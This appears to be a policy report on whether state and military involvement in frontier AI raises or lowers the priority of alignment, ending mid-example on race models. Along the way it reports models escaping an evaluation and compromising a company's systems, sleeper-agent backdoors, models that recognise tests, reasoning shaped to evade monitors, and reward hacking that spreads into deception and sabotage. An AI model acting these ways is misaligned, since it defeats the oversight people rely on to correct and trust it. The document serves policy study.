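# Does government and defence involvement in frontier AI change how alignment is prioritised?

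## Forms of government involvement and ways to measure priority

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, build these models, and governments are increasingly involved in their work. Governments buy and test the models, fund research on them, write rules for them, and have at times held back their release. Some people propose that governments own the projects outright.

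People disagree about whether this involvement makes AI safer. Some expect a state to insist on care where competing companies would not. Others expect states, especially their armed forces, to treat advanced AI as a weapon or a way to achieve more with the same forces, and to want it quickly. Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue its intended objectives.

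### Alignment and loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends. The company that trains a model and the ministry that buys it may want different things from it, so under this definition the model can be aligned to one and misaligned to the other.

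*Off Target* (2026), by Caleb Withers and co-authors, describes two experiments that show what misalignment looks like. It is a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In the first experiment, researchers trained a game-playing program to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. The program reached it every time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. In the second experiment, the fault lay in the reward. Human judges watched a robot arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object, and the arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

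Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it. Researchers set different thresholds for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Uuk and colleagues apply it as soon as developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. If an agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of a test and kept going until engineers shut it down a few days later, the incident would meet Uuk and colleagues' definition but probably not the report's.

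Uuk and colleagues point out that a perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but an unaligned one may also stay under control if its operators use enough safeguards. A government that fears loss of control can therefore spend its money on monitoring and isolated computers while doing nothing about the model's goals. That might be sensible, but it would show attention to safety rather than to alignment.

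The evidence that current systems could escape control is limited and becoming dated. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of systems released up to mid-2025 and judged the case "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The concern has since become less hypothetical. Tom's Hardware reports in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that in July 2026 OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

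### What alignment is not

The problem most similar to misalignment is ordinary unreliability. In 1991 a timing error in a Patriot missile battery's software let an Iraqi Scud through at Dhahran, killing 28 American soldiers. The battery had the right objective but failed to achieve it. According to CNAS, a misaligned system differs in several ways. More capability usually fixes an unreliable system but makes a misaligned one better at pursuing the wrong objective, so an improved targeting system might find the wrong targets faster. Testing may miss misalignment because a system with the wrong objective appears to behave correctly until conditions change. A misaligned system's errors also tend to go in the same direction and add up, whereas an unreliable system's errors scatter.

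A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, usually because its developer trained it to. If the developer intended the refusal, the model is behaving as an aligned system should, even if the user is annoyed. A model that never refuses may still be misaligned. The distinction between refusal and misalignment matters more in defence than elsewhere because, as CNAS notes, military and intelligence work calls for secrecy, deception and the use of force, which conflict with the helpful, honest and harmless behaviour that developers usually train for. An army that asks for fewer refusals is not thereby asking for worse alignment, though the retraining may worsen alignment as a side effect.

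When some politicians complain about a chatbot's values, they mean the political slant of its answers. Slant can be an alignment failure, if a developer wanted neutral answers and training produced partisan ones. But most disputes about slant concern which intentions a developer should have, and a model with any political slant may be faithfully carrying out its developer's intentions.

The Pentagon's own definitions blur these distinctions. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, publishes a lexicon of AI terms. For generative AI, the lexicon defines alignment as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". Its entry for "alignment problem" concerns answers that do not match people's moral or aesthetic preferences. The office files both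 entries under ethics and governance, and data poisoning and adversarial attacks under security. On this definition, a preachy tone or an unwanted refusal would count as poor alignment, but the program that ran past the coin would hardly count, since nobody's values were at issue. A glossary is weak evidence of what officials do, but it is a reason to check what a defence document means by alignment. CNAS observes that the department's January 2026 AI strategy uses the word without defining it.

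### The roles a government can play

A government can be a frontier developer's customer, tester, funder, rule-maker, controller or owner, and often fills several of these roles at once. A customer buys access to models and can write requirements into the contract. A tester runs its own evaluations, which may reveal misbehaviour but do not by themselves oblige anyone to fix it. A funder can pay for alignment research that companies neglect. A rule-maker sets legal duties, such as reporting accidents or submitting to audits. A controller makes decisions the company would otherwise make, such as who may use a model or whether a large training run may start, but the company stays privately owned. An owner holds the company or the project itself. People usually picture ownership as a centralised project modelled on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

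Some writers on AI governance use the term "soft nationalization" for a government role between rule-maker and owner, in which the government gains increasing control over private developers through contracts, security rules and oversight, without public ownership. The argument for expecting this in the United States is that private American companies lead the field and their models increasingly matter to national security. American governments of both parties have long aimed to keep a military and technological lead, so, on this argument, the government will want more say over these companies. Buying firms worth more than a trillion dollars each would meet legal and political resistance, and might slow the AI development in which the government wants to keep its lead. Smaller steps would give the government most of what it wants. It could place liaison officers in the companies, require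 security clearances for researchers, classify research, approve large training runs in advance, cap computing power or take a seat on the board, and it would add such steps one at a time in response to events.

One objection is that the term covers too much. Most American industries live with inspections and government contracts, and nobody describes them as nationalized or even softly nationalized. It seems better to reserve the term for cases where such measures have accumulated to the point that the state makes decisions the company used to make. A second objection, more relevant to alignment, is that the theory predicts how much control a government will take but not what it will use that control for. The same government liaison could press a company to hold back a model that misbehaves in testing, or to deliver it to the armed forces sooner.

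The US government now plays most of these roles. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a large customer. According to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), its GenAI.mil platform gave defence personnel Google's Gemini for sensitive but unclassified work, with other models to follow at every level of classification. The CDAO also describes Agent Network, a project run with the military command for the Indo-Pacific and due to produce its first targeting agents within a year. CAISI, a centre in the Commerce Department, tests models. In June 2026 the White House acted as a controller by telling OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview. In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, the journalist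 Shakeel Hashim (2026) saw this as the clearest sign yet of a licensing regime, and complained that the regime had no defined standard for what makes a model safe to release.

Britain mainly tests frontier models and funds safety research, through its AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Chinese state backs domestic developers. It is also a customer, since the People's Liberation Army has, according to CNAS, been looking to build Chinese language models into its command and intelligence systems.

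### Four measures of priority

Priority is how alignment ranks against other work. A government or company can do more alignment work every year and still give it lower priority if its other work grows faster. Nobody can observe this ranking directly, so it has to be inferred from indirect signs, four of which are reasonably accessible.

| Measure | Counts as a rise | Counts as a fall |
|---|---|---|
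| Stated policy | A document treats unintended objectives as a problem of their own and gives someone a duty to deal with them | The duty disappears, or the document ranks speed above it |
| Money and staff | Alignment work takes a larger share of budget, people or computing power | The share shrinks, even if the total grows |
| Authority to delay or stop | Someone gains the power to halt training or use over signs of misalignment, and uses it | The power lapses, or officials override it |
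| What is tested or changed in practice | Testers look for misaligned behaviour and developers alter models in response | Tests cover only capability or refusals, or findings lead to no change |

Stated policy deserves the least weight when it stands alone, because statements are easy to make. Tom's Hardware quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe, who thinks that many companies' safety views are sincere but that commercial considerations also matter a great deal, since cheaper rivals threaten the companies now asking for stricter rules. Officials have their own motives too. A change in policy wording can still matter if contracts or budgets later follow it.

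The third measure requires checking why a release was delayed. When the White House held back GPT-5.6, it showed that the American government could stop a release. Its reported worry was that the model would be useful for cyberattacks, a concern about how people might use a model that follows instructions. The delay is evidence of attention to alignment only if the same officials would also act on signs that a model was pursuing its own objectives.

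Practice is the most telling of the four but also the hardest to interpret, because models increasingly recognise tests. CNAS cites Anthropic's finding that, in some alignment evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 percent of the time that it might be under test, compared with less than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with that awareness, it misbehaved more. A better score may therefore reflect better recognition of the test.

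Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes detect an intention to deceive in that text. CNAS warns that if a procurement office rejects models whose reasoning contains such signs, developers have an incentive to train models to stop showing them without correcting the underlying behaviour. A government that tests for alignment more often could therefore end up with systems whose faults are harder to detect.

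### The commercial baseline

No one can observe the same company in the same year with and without government involvement, so the effect of that involvement on the priority of alignment is hard to isolate. Governments seek out the companies with the strongest models, and those companies would face the hardest alignment problems anyway. Rising capability also draws in officials and alarms researchers at the same time, so government involvement and the priority of alignment can increase together without either causing the other. The practical substitute is to compare what happens under government influence with what companies do in commercial competition, but the commercial baseline is poorly measured.

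The best-known figure for safety staffing comes from *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, by the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026). In March 2026 she made a rough count of the people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. She found about 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, according to *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on her column. The numbers ranged from roughly 200 people at OpenAI to two or three at xAI. The count does not define "safety", a label that can cover alignment research, attack testing, content moderation and policy. If the 373 include people in those other jobs, fewer work on alignment itself, but nobody outside the companies can say how many fewer.

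The staff totals behind such percentages also change fast. In *Anthropic*, an organisation chart on the news site The Information, Palazzolo put the company's workforce at around 3,000 in May 2026, about ten times an earlier count. Growth on that scale can halve a safety team's share of staff even if nobody leaves the team. For the field as a whole, including charities and universities, Longterm Wiki summarises an estimate by Stephen McAleese of about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, spread over 119 organisations. Technical research grew by 21 percent a year, but policy and governance work grew much faster, leaving only a little over half of the 1,100 in technical research.

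Other indicators are weaker. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which measured safety's share of published research, describes the link between that share and real priorities as dubious. Companies can also do alignment work they never publish. Job advertisements are similarly unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cautions that a single listing may produce one hire, ten or none.

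Computing power may matter more than staff, since alignment researchers need it to train and test models. No public figures allow a comparison of how much compute each company uses for alignment. The sums that are public cover total compute. For example, critics of Anthropic cite compute deals worth 500 billion dollars and heavy internal use of compute to speed up AI research, with no indication of how much goes to alignment.

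That criticism comes from an exchange between Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which Zvi describes and assesses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering biological content and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin pointed to the company's revised safety policy, which dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop, and to a separate compliance framework that places no binding requirements on models used internally. Zvi, who follows the companies closely and does not favour fast development, accepts that Amodei's examples were sacrifices. Both lists can be accurate. They suggest that companies are more likely to keep voluntary commitments when doing so means losing sales than when it means losing their lead, though one company's record is weak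 evidence for that.

The evidence from OpenAI is also mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that the share of misaligned outcomes on one internal safety benchmark for computer use fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But when OpenAI tested Astra's ability to evade oversight, it found the model's written reasoning harder to monitor. OpenAI produced all of these figures itself. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, resigned because he considered the industry careless. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week.

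CNAS offers an explanation for this mixture. Developers have a commercial reason to work on alignment, because customers will not give important tasks to a system they cannot trust, and several releases since early 2025 have combined greater capability with less misbehaviour. But competition also rewards companies for being visibly ahead now. A company that moves scarce researchers and computing power to the problems of future models immediately has less of both for its current products, and it shares the benefit with its rivals. By this reasoning, competition should produce plenty of work on faults that customers notice and too little on faults that appear only in more capable systems. A government that wanted to raise the priority of alignment would have its clearest opportunity in the second kind of work, and the most direct method would be to fund research.

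The baseline is no longer purely commercial, either. The Department of Defense signed contracts with frontier developers in 2025, and a year later the White House was approving OpenAI's customers. Records from before those contracts come closer to showing competition without government involvement, but they cover weaker models that could do much less damage if misaligned.

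## Arguments that state control would help or harm alignment

Commercial competition seems to give companies too little reason to work on faults that will appear only in more capable systems. A state might supply the patience and money for this work, or it might replace commercial pressure with military pressure and make the problem worse. Most writing on the question is about whether the American government should gather the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, into a single project. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) wrote in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that he knew of no national government running a frontier AI project, so both sides argue from incentives and analogies. Most of the writers work for research groups that already worry about AI risk, and a general or a procurement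 officer might weigh the same points differently.

### Competition between companies

The simplest argument for state control is that a company that pauses to fix a model loses ground to companies that don't. If the government merged them, no domestic rival could exploit the delay. Bostrom sets out this argument, although he opposes nationalization. A leading developer may need to slow down once its AI reaches some critical level, so that its alignment team can build and test more safeguards, but it can't slow down much when a less careful rival is close behind.

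Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) argues in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government project could set one list of danger thresholds for halting development and keep to it, with no domestic rival to take advantage. Frontier companies have published policies that promise to halt development if a model crosses certain thresholds, but the version of Anthropic's policy she cites let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it.

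Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that the gain would be large. Teams inside one project can still race each other. A government can also restrain several companies through regulation, for example by requiring approval before they train a much more capable model. And competition sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference.

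That last condition limits the argument, because customers can't easily tell when a model has learned the wrong objective but behaves well for now.

Whether merging companies would help also depends on the alternative. It would remove a real pressure if the companies would otherwise be lightly regulated, but add little if they would be well regulated. Forethought thinks good regulation is feasible but says it might be wrong about this, since good rules are hard to write for a young field. It also notes that a good central project and good regulation of several companies both depend on a competent government, so an incompetent one might well mishandle either.

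Even if a single project is best, the state need not own it. Bostrom describes an arrangement in which the government licenses one company, bans or absorbs its competitors, and leaves the shares with investors around the world. The company would be as free from domestic rivals as a nationalized project.

### Rivalry between states and the security of a lead

The argument that state control would harm alignment is strongest when applied to international competition. Merging American companies would still leave Chinese ones. Companies compete for customers under shared laws, whereas governments have armies and intelligence services, and some have long distrusted each other.

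*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a scenario it calls the US National Project. Barnett and Scher belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier development. In the scenario, the American government takes growing control over AI at home, tries to hold other countries back, and builds systems far smarter than human experts. It may be seeking a "decisive strategic advantage", a military lead so large that no other state could resist it. Other governments would probably see the project as a weapons programme. China might start its own or try to sabotage the American one, and the paper lists a Russian nuclear threat as another possible response. Company-led development looks more like ordinary business and gives China less reason for alarm.

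The harm to alignment would come from rushing. Barnett and Scher argue that people need to move slowly both to notice problems and to solve them, so a racing project will solve only the easiest ones. One of the possible failures they list is that alignment turns out to be easy, but the project still gets it wrong because it rushed.

Defenders of centralisation reply that if one project pooled all the West's computing power, it might get so far ahead of China that it could stop for months at the critical stage without losing its lead. Forethought can't tell whether centralising would lengthen or shorten that lead. Pooling would speed the project up, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down. China might also centralise, perhaps faster, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan.

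There is a political difficulty as well. A government that justified the project by the need to beat China would struggle to order a pause, even with a comfortable lead. This seems to me the weakest point in the defence,

 because a lead helps alignment only if somebody spends it on alignment.

A leading developer also gains little by pausing for safety work if a rival can steal its model at any time. A model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that anyone with enough computers can copy and run. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by RAND, an American research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop well-resourced states from stealing weights.

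Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects it to face more serious attacks, and sooner. A very large project would also have more staff and buildings to secure. The government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them, so the security argument supports government help more clearly than government control. The argument also mostly concerns theft, and even a model that is perfectly protected from theft can have the wrong objective.

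States can make treaties, which gives them an advantage over companies. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons while competing to build them. Hastings-Woodhouse points to their Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, which tested seismic methods for checking compliance with a limit on nuclear tests. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project but concede that it might make a later halt simpler, because fewer developers would have to agree. Bostrom would reduce rivalry between states by letting foreign governments and citizens buy voting shares in the leading American company. He admits that this would not persuade rivals to give up their own projects now, though it might make those projects less urgent.

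### Accountability and expertise

One argument for state control is that a government is better suited than a company to guard against loss of control of AI. A company that releases a dangerous system keeps the profits but bears only part of the damage, and no company could pay for the harm that loss of control would cause. A government has to deal with the damage across the whole country and answer to voters for it. It can also wait longer for results, since it doesn't depend on next year's sales.

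But a government is accountable only to its own citizens, while a system that escaped control would also affect people in other countries. Bostrom notes that Americans make up 4.2 percent of the world's people, so an American state project would exclude the other 95.8 percent from ownership and influence. He compares the options using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates about 0.96 for a nationalized project, even if every American has an equal say in it, and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

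These figures describe who would hold money and influence, but they don't show that shareholders would care more about alignment than voters do. Bostrom expects the owners of such a powerful company to think about more than profit, since its products could transform their own lives, but index funds rarely act on such concerns.

Voters can also hold a government to account only for what they know about. Bostrom points out that only a few congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed. A secret AGI project might be no more open.

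Critics add that officials know less than company researchers about loss of control. CNAS reports that most people with the relevant technical skills work in the private sector and urges national security agencies to hire people who understand frontier alignment research. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the government's usual auditors, the inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, have the technical expertise to examine an AGI project.

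A government could close much of this gap by hiring. A central project would probably absorb many of the companies' researchers, and CNAS suggests giving experts security clearances in advance and keeping them on standby. But technically skilled hires might not understand the risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic AI risk.

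A government AGI project may find it easier to acquire expertise than to make its leaders concerned about alignment. Defence officials have long experience of technologies that give one state power over another, and they will readily see AGI as one more. They are less familiar with the threat of a system that pursues its own objectives. It is therefore easier to persuade a government that AGI is powerful than that it might be uncontrollable, and a government that believes only the first will want to hurry. Barnett and Scher treat it as an open research question how to ensure that a project's leaders believe in the danger and care about preventing it.

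### Secrecy and outside researchers

A state project would classify much of its work, so outside researchers could no longer examine the most capable models. Alignment research depends on outside researchers more than most engineering does. CNAS recommends a wide range of independent evaluators because one team may bring out dangerous behaviour that another misses, and because developers have a conflict of interest when they judge their own models.

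Researchers at Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until a particular trigger made them do something harmful. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. CNAS concludes that anyone deciding whether to use a model for high-stakes work needs to know how the developer trained it, as well as how it answers test questions. In a classified project, only insiders would have that information.

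Companies keep secrets too, and a government could give its own inspectors access that a company would refuse to outsiders. Open publication also helps rivals catch up. Some compromises may be possible. CNAS describes cryptographic methods that let third parties check a developer's claims about its training data, but adapting them to protect the developer's intellectual property is harder and still needs research. Hastings-Woodhouse would put some of the research outside the project's secure core so that foreign partners and people with lower clearances could take part.

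But whoever grants access by policy can withdraw it. Forethought makes this point more generally about checks on a central project. When there are several companies, they monitor each other because their survival depends on it, but outsiders can monitor a single project only as long as the people running it allow.

### Concentrated power

Concentrated power is mainly a political worry, but it matters for alignment because a system can be aligned to one party and misaligned to another. Forethought is concerned about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a small group while it appears to serve its official users. A single project would make this easier to do and harder to discover, since fewer independent experts could expose it and no rival would have similarly capable systems. Better alignment techniques would not help, and might make a secret loyalty more reliable.

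Barnett and Scher are not convinced that having several companies would spread power much more widely. They expect the present course to produce extreme inequality anyway, and they note that even with many developers, someone trying to seize power could still use extortion and similar methods. They call the net effect unclear.

This disagreement reflects different estimates of the danger from AI itself. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, a lower estimate than many others in the field give, and so gives great weight to the risk of coups and dictatorship. Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon. Someone who shares their estimate would accept a good deal of concentrated power in exchange for a real reduction in that risk. Barnett and Scher still oppose a national project because they don't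 believe it would achieve that reduction.

### Whether armed forces need aligned systems

The most developed argument that defence involvement could help alignment is in a working paper that CNAS published in March 2026, and it starts from military self-interest. Until recently, the main limit on military AI was that models couldn't plan an operation or analyse messy intelligence without help. The paper argues that as models improve, the main limit will become how far militaries trust them.

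Organisations restrict what their AI systems can access and do. A model that analyses intelligence has access to only some of the data, one that helps to plan operations has no authority to carry them out, and one that assists with cyber operations works in an isolated environment under human supervision. These restrictions sacrifice more usefulness as models improve, because a more capable model could do more with all the files or with access to the open internet. An armed force can lift the restrictions safely only if it has good reason to think the model will pursue the intended objective. According to CNAS, the advantage will therefore go to whichever country can field systems it can rely on.

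If that is right, a defence ministry has a selfish reason to pay for alignment, and its support wouldn't depend on officials worrying about human extinction. CNAS wants the government to fund the research that companies neglect, through bodies such as the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. It also wants agencies to run exercises in which a team plays a misaligned model and tries to get past the safeguards.

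Even if the argument is right about what armed forces will need, they may buy something else. A commander who distrusts a model can wait for a better-aligned one, add more monitoring, or lift the restrictions anyway and accept the risk. CNAS reports that pressure to relax restrictions is already growing, and quotes the Pentagon's view that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment. Aiming for trust also doesn't guarantee alignment, because tests can miss a wrong objective and leave a buyer confident in a misaligned system.

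The same paper supplies much of the case that military use makes alignment harder. War produces situations that nobody foresaw in training, and enemies will deliberately create more of them. A model that learned the wrong objective is most likely to reveal it in those conditions. CNAS also raises a much more speculative possibility, that the many stories about military AI turning on its operators could make models behave worse. There is some evidence that stories about treacherous machines in the training data have this effect.

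Authorised deception is a harder problem because the right behaviour depends on who is asking and who gave permission. A military model might have to mislead an enemy officer but tell its own commander the truth, or withhold a document from one user and give it to another with the right clearance. A flat rule about honesty can't cover these cases. CNAS warns that secrecy, deception and rule-breaking could spread from authorised settings into unauthorised ones. For example, a model might secretly store passwords so that it could act later, or report its operators to outsiders without permission.

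Experiments on reward hacking, in which a model cheats on the scoring of a task instead of doing it, suggest that such spread can happen. Models that learned to cheat in one setting became more willing to deceive and sabotage in others. But the same research found that when the training framed cheating as acceptable, the models did not learn to see themselves as breaking rules, and the wider misbehaviour did not follow. By analogy, a clear statement of who may authorise deception, and when, might limit it to those cases. CNAS notes that leading developers already write specifications that rank the authorities a model should obey. The analogy is loose, however, because cheating on a coding test is very different from deceiving an enemy, and the paper acknowledges that researchers have done little work on whether military settings make models misbehave more.

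CNAS also expected national security agencies to be among the first to face models that could copy themselves to outside computers, because those agencies are likely to use the strongest hacking models. But the Hugging Face break-in four months later began in a civilian company's own evaluation, so civilian developers may face this kind of danger at least as early as the armed forces.

The CNAS paper advises agencies with sensitive work to buy from at least two independent developers, which is an argument against a single national project. If every agency used the same family of models, one alignment fault could affect them all. Many safety techniques also use one model to check another, which works only if the two are about equally capable and were built separately enough not to share the same faults.

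### The view that design decides

Forethought is very uncertain whether centralisation would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. It is more confident that how well either approach is carried out matters more than the number of projects. A central project might, for instance, do only the initial training and safety testing, then share near-frontier models with companies that adapt and sell them.

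This position is reasonable, but supporters can use it to defend almost any proposal by assuming a good design. It is useful only when someone specifies the design and explains why it would survive pressure to go faster.

Hastings-Woodhouse makes the most detailed attempt to say how to reduce the risks if the government centralises AGI development, though she takes no position on whether it should. She announces four high-level priorities but sets out only three. She says the project should keep assessing how hard alignment is, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. The first would make alignment part of the project's purpose, because evidence that alignment was too hard would be a reason to stop.

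She then proposes seven safety features, the first of which concerns information. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel, using a representative if they wanted to stay anonymous.

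The second feature is a set of rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could order an immediate halt to a training run, just as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A designated colleague would carry out the order, and would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. Before each new stage of development, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe.

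The third feature is a civilian-led board of technical experts that would judge those safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board binding power over large training runs and over the use of new models inside the project, with a supermajority required for decisions that might be irreversible. The fourth feature is internal oversight by two separate teams, one to audit whether the project followed its rules and whether those rules worked, and the other to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

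The first of the other three features is an intelligence division, which would track rival countries and plan for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempted coup. It would be separate from the people building AGI, because they might exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. The second is a verification project, which would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping to an agreement to limit AI. The third is a plan for AI systems that do AI research, including a limit on how much they could speed it up. If they made development thirty times faster, people would need at least thirty times as many hours to review the work.

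The design improves most on current company policies in its authority to delay or stop development. Anthropic could drop its own commitment to pause, whereas abolishing a board created by Congress would require a new law. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for much more capable models in time, so her rules would probably force the project to pause. A government that had launched the project to beat China would have to accept in advance that its own rules might stop the project.

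The evidence behind the proposals is thin. Hastings-Woodhouse describes her method only as semi-structured interviews, which combine prepared questions with follow-ups, with experts in AI safety and governance. She doesn't report how many people she interviewed, who they were or what she asked, so readers can't tell whether a given feature had wide support or came from one person. Such interviews are good for finding mechanisms and problems that an author working alone would miss, but they can't show how common an opinion is or whether a board or a dissent channel would keep working in a real race. The precedents from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing are better evidence of whether these measures would work, although those industries understand their hazards far better than AI developers do.

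### A national project or an allied one

Barnett and Scher compare the risks of a national project with those of three alternatives. In "Light-Touch", companies keep developing AI with little government intervention. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by threatening to attack rival projects. In "Off Switch and Halt", which Barnett and Scher favour, governments build the means to stop dangerous development worldwide and then use them.

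| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by Barnett and Scher, who already wanted a halt, but they are still informative about what state control might change. Barnett and Scher list the central ability to impose safeguards as an advantage of a national project, yet they rate its risk of losing control as high, the same as for lightly regulated companies. They expect it to reduce misuse, since a government can keep powerful models away from terrorists. In their view, a national project would be better at controlling who uses AI but not clearly better at aligning it.

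Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to carry out the largest training runs at shared, heavily guarded sites. He argues that this could be safer, more legitimate and less hostile than a project run by one country or a large technology company. The partners would begin with a pilot, increase their investment according to its results, absorb the remaining projects, and then seek agreements with adversaries.

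The partnership is one of four institutions in the plan. Countries would also regulate frontier training at home, an international agency would check their rules, and only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips. Domestic rules might require a developer to submit a safety case before a large training run, and regulators could refuse permission. If the allied project had to pass the same checks, regulators outside the project would judge its safety. In the national-project scenario, one government both builds the system and decides whether it is safe, unless Congress creates something like the board that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

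Bostrom thinks that staff from many countries would make espionage hard to prevent, even in a project limited to allies. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more and more computing power, which only a few very rich organisations can afford. If better algorithms made frontier training cheap, or if developers could spread it across many small sites, control over chips would give governments much less influence. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build. In September 2024, he counted an American executive order on AI among the first steps already taken, but President Trump revoked it four months later.

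The two proposals also differ over when to negotiate with rivals. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the allied project has absorbed the others and can presumably bargain from strength. Barnett and Scher want countries to build the means for a joint halt first, because they doubt that any lead would last long enough for anyone to solve alignment. If they are right about how much time alignment needs, an agreement at the end of the allied plan would come too late. Otherwise, the allied lead might give the partners enough time, if they agreed to use it.

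## What race models predict about safety effort

Whether a lead leaves time for alignment work depends on how large it is and how badly the rivals want to win. Researchers have modelled this problem mathematically since 2013. Their models help identify which facts would make state control raise or lower safety effort, but they can't show what governments will do.

### The basic model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety effort between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety effort, so a winner with a safety effort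 of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of its closest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety effort s, the rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety effort below s − D. It then wins, and its expected payoff is just under s − D, because its safety effort is also its chance of success. If the rival stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, which gives the rival an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. Overtaking isn't worth the risk as long as

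s − D ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore does best with a safety effort of D/e, up to the maximum of 1, because less would add needless risk and more would tempt the rival to overtake. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average outcome when teams' capabilities vary at random. More teams usually means a smaller gap between the top two, and so less safety. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is at its maximum, their formula gives an 83 percent chance of disaster with five teams and 67 percent with two. The model assumes that a winner without precautions always causes a disaster, so these figures aren't forecasts. The result is still a formal argument for merging companies, and they suggest encouraging teams to merge.

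Their calculation assumes the same level of enmity between every pair of teams, although they note that the level could vary. It therefore can't cover a merger that removes a domestic competitor but makes a foreign one more hostile.

### A worked example of a merger

The following example uses invented numbers. It lets enmity vary and applies the formula separately to each pairing of the leader with a rival. The lowest result sets the leader's safety effort.

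Suppose two domestic firms are 0.1 apart, with an enmity of 0.4, and a foreign rival is 0.3 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.6. The domestic competitor limits the leader to a safety effort of 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The foreign rival alone would allow 0.5, so the domestic race holds safety effort down. The government then merges the two firms.

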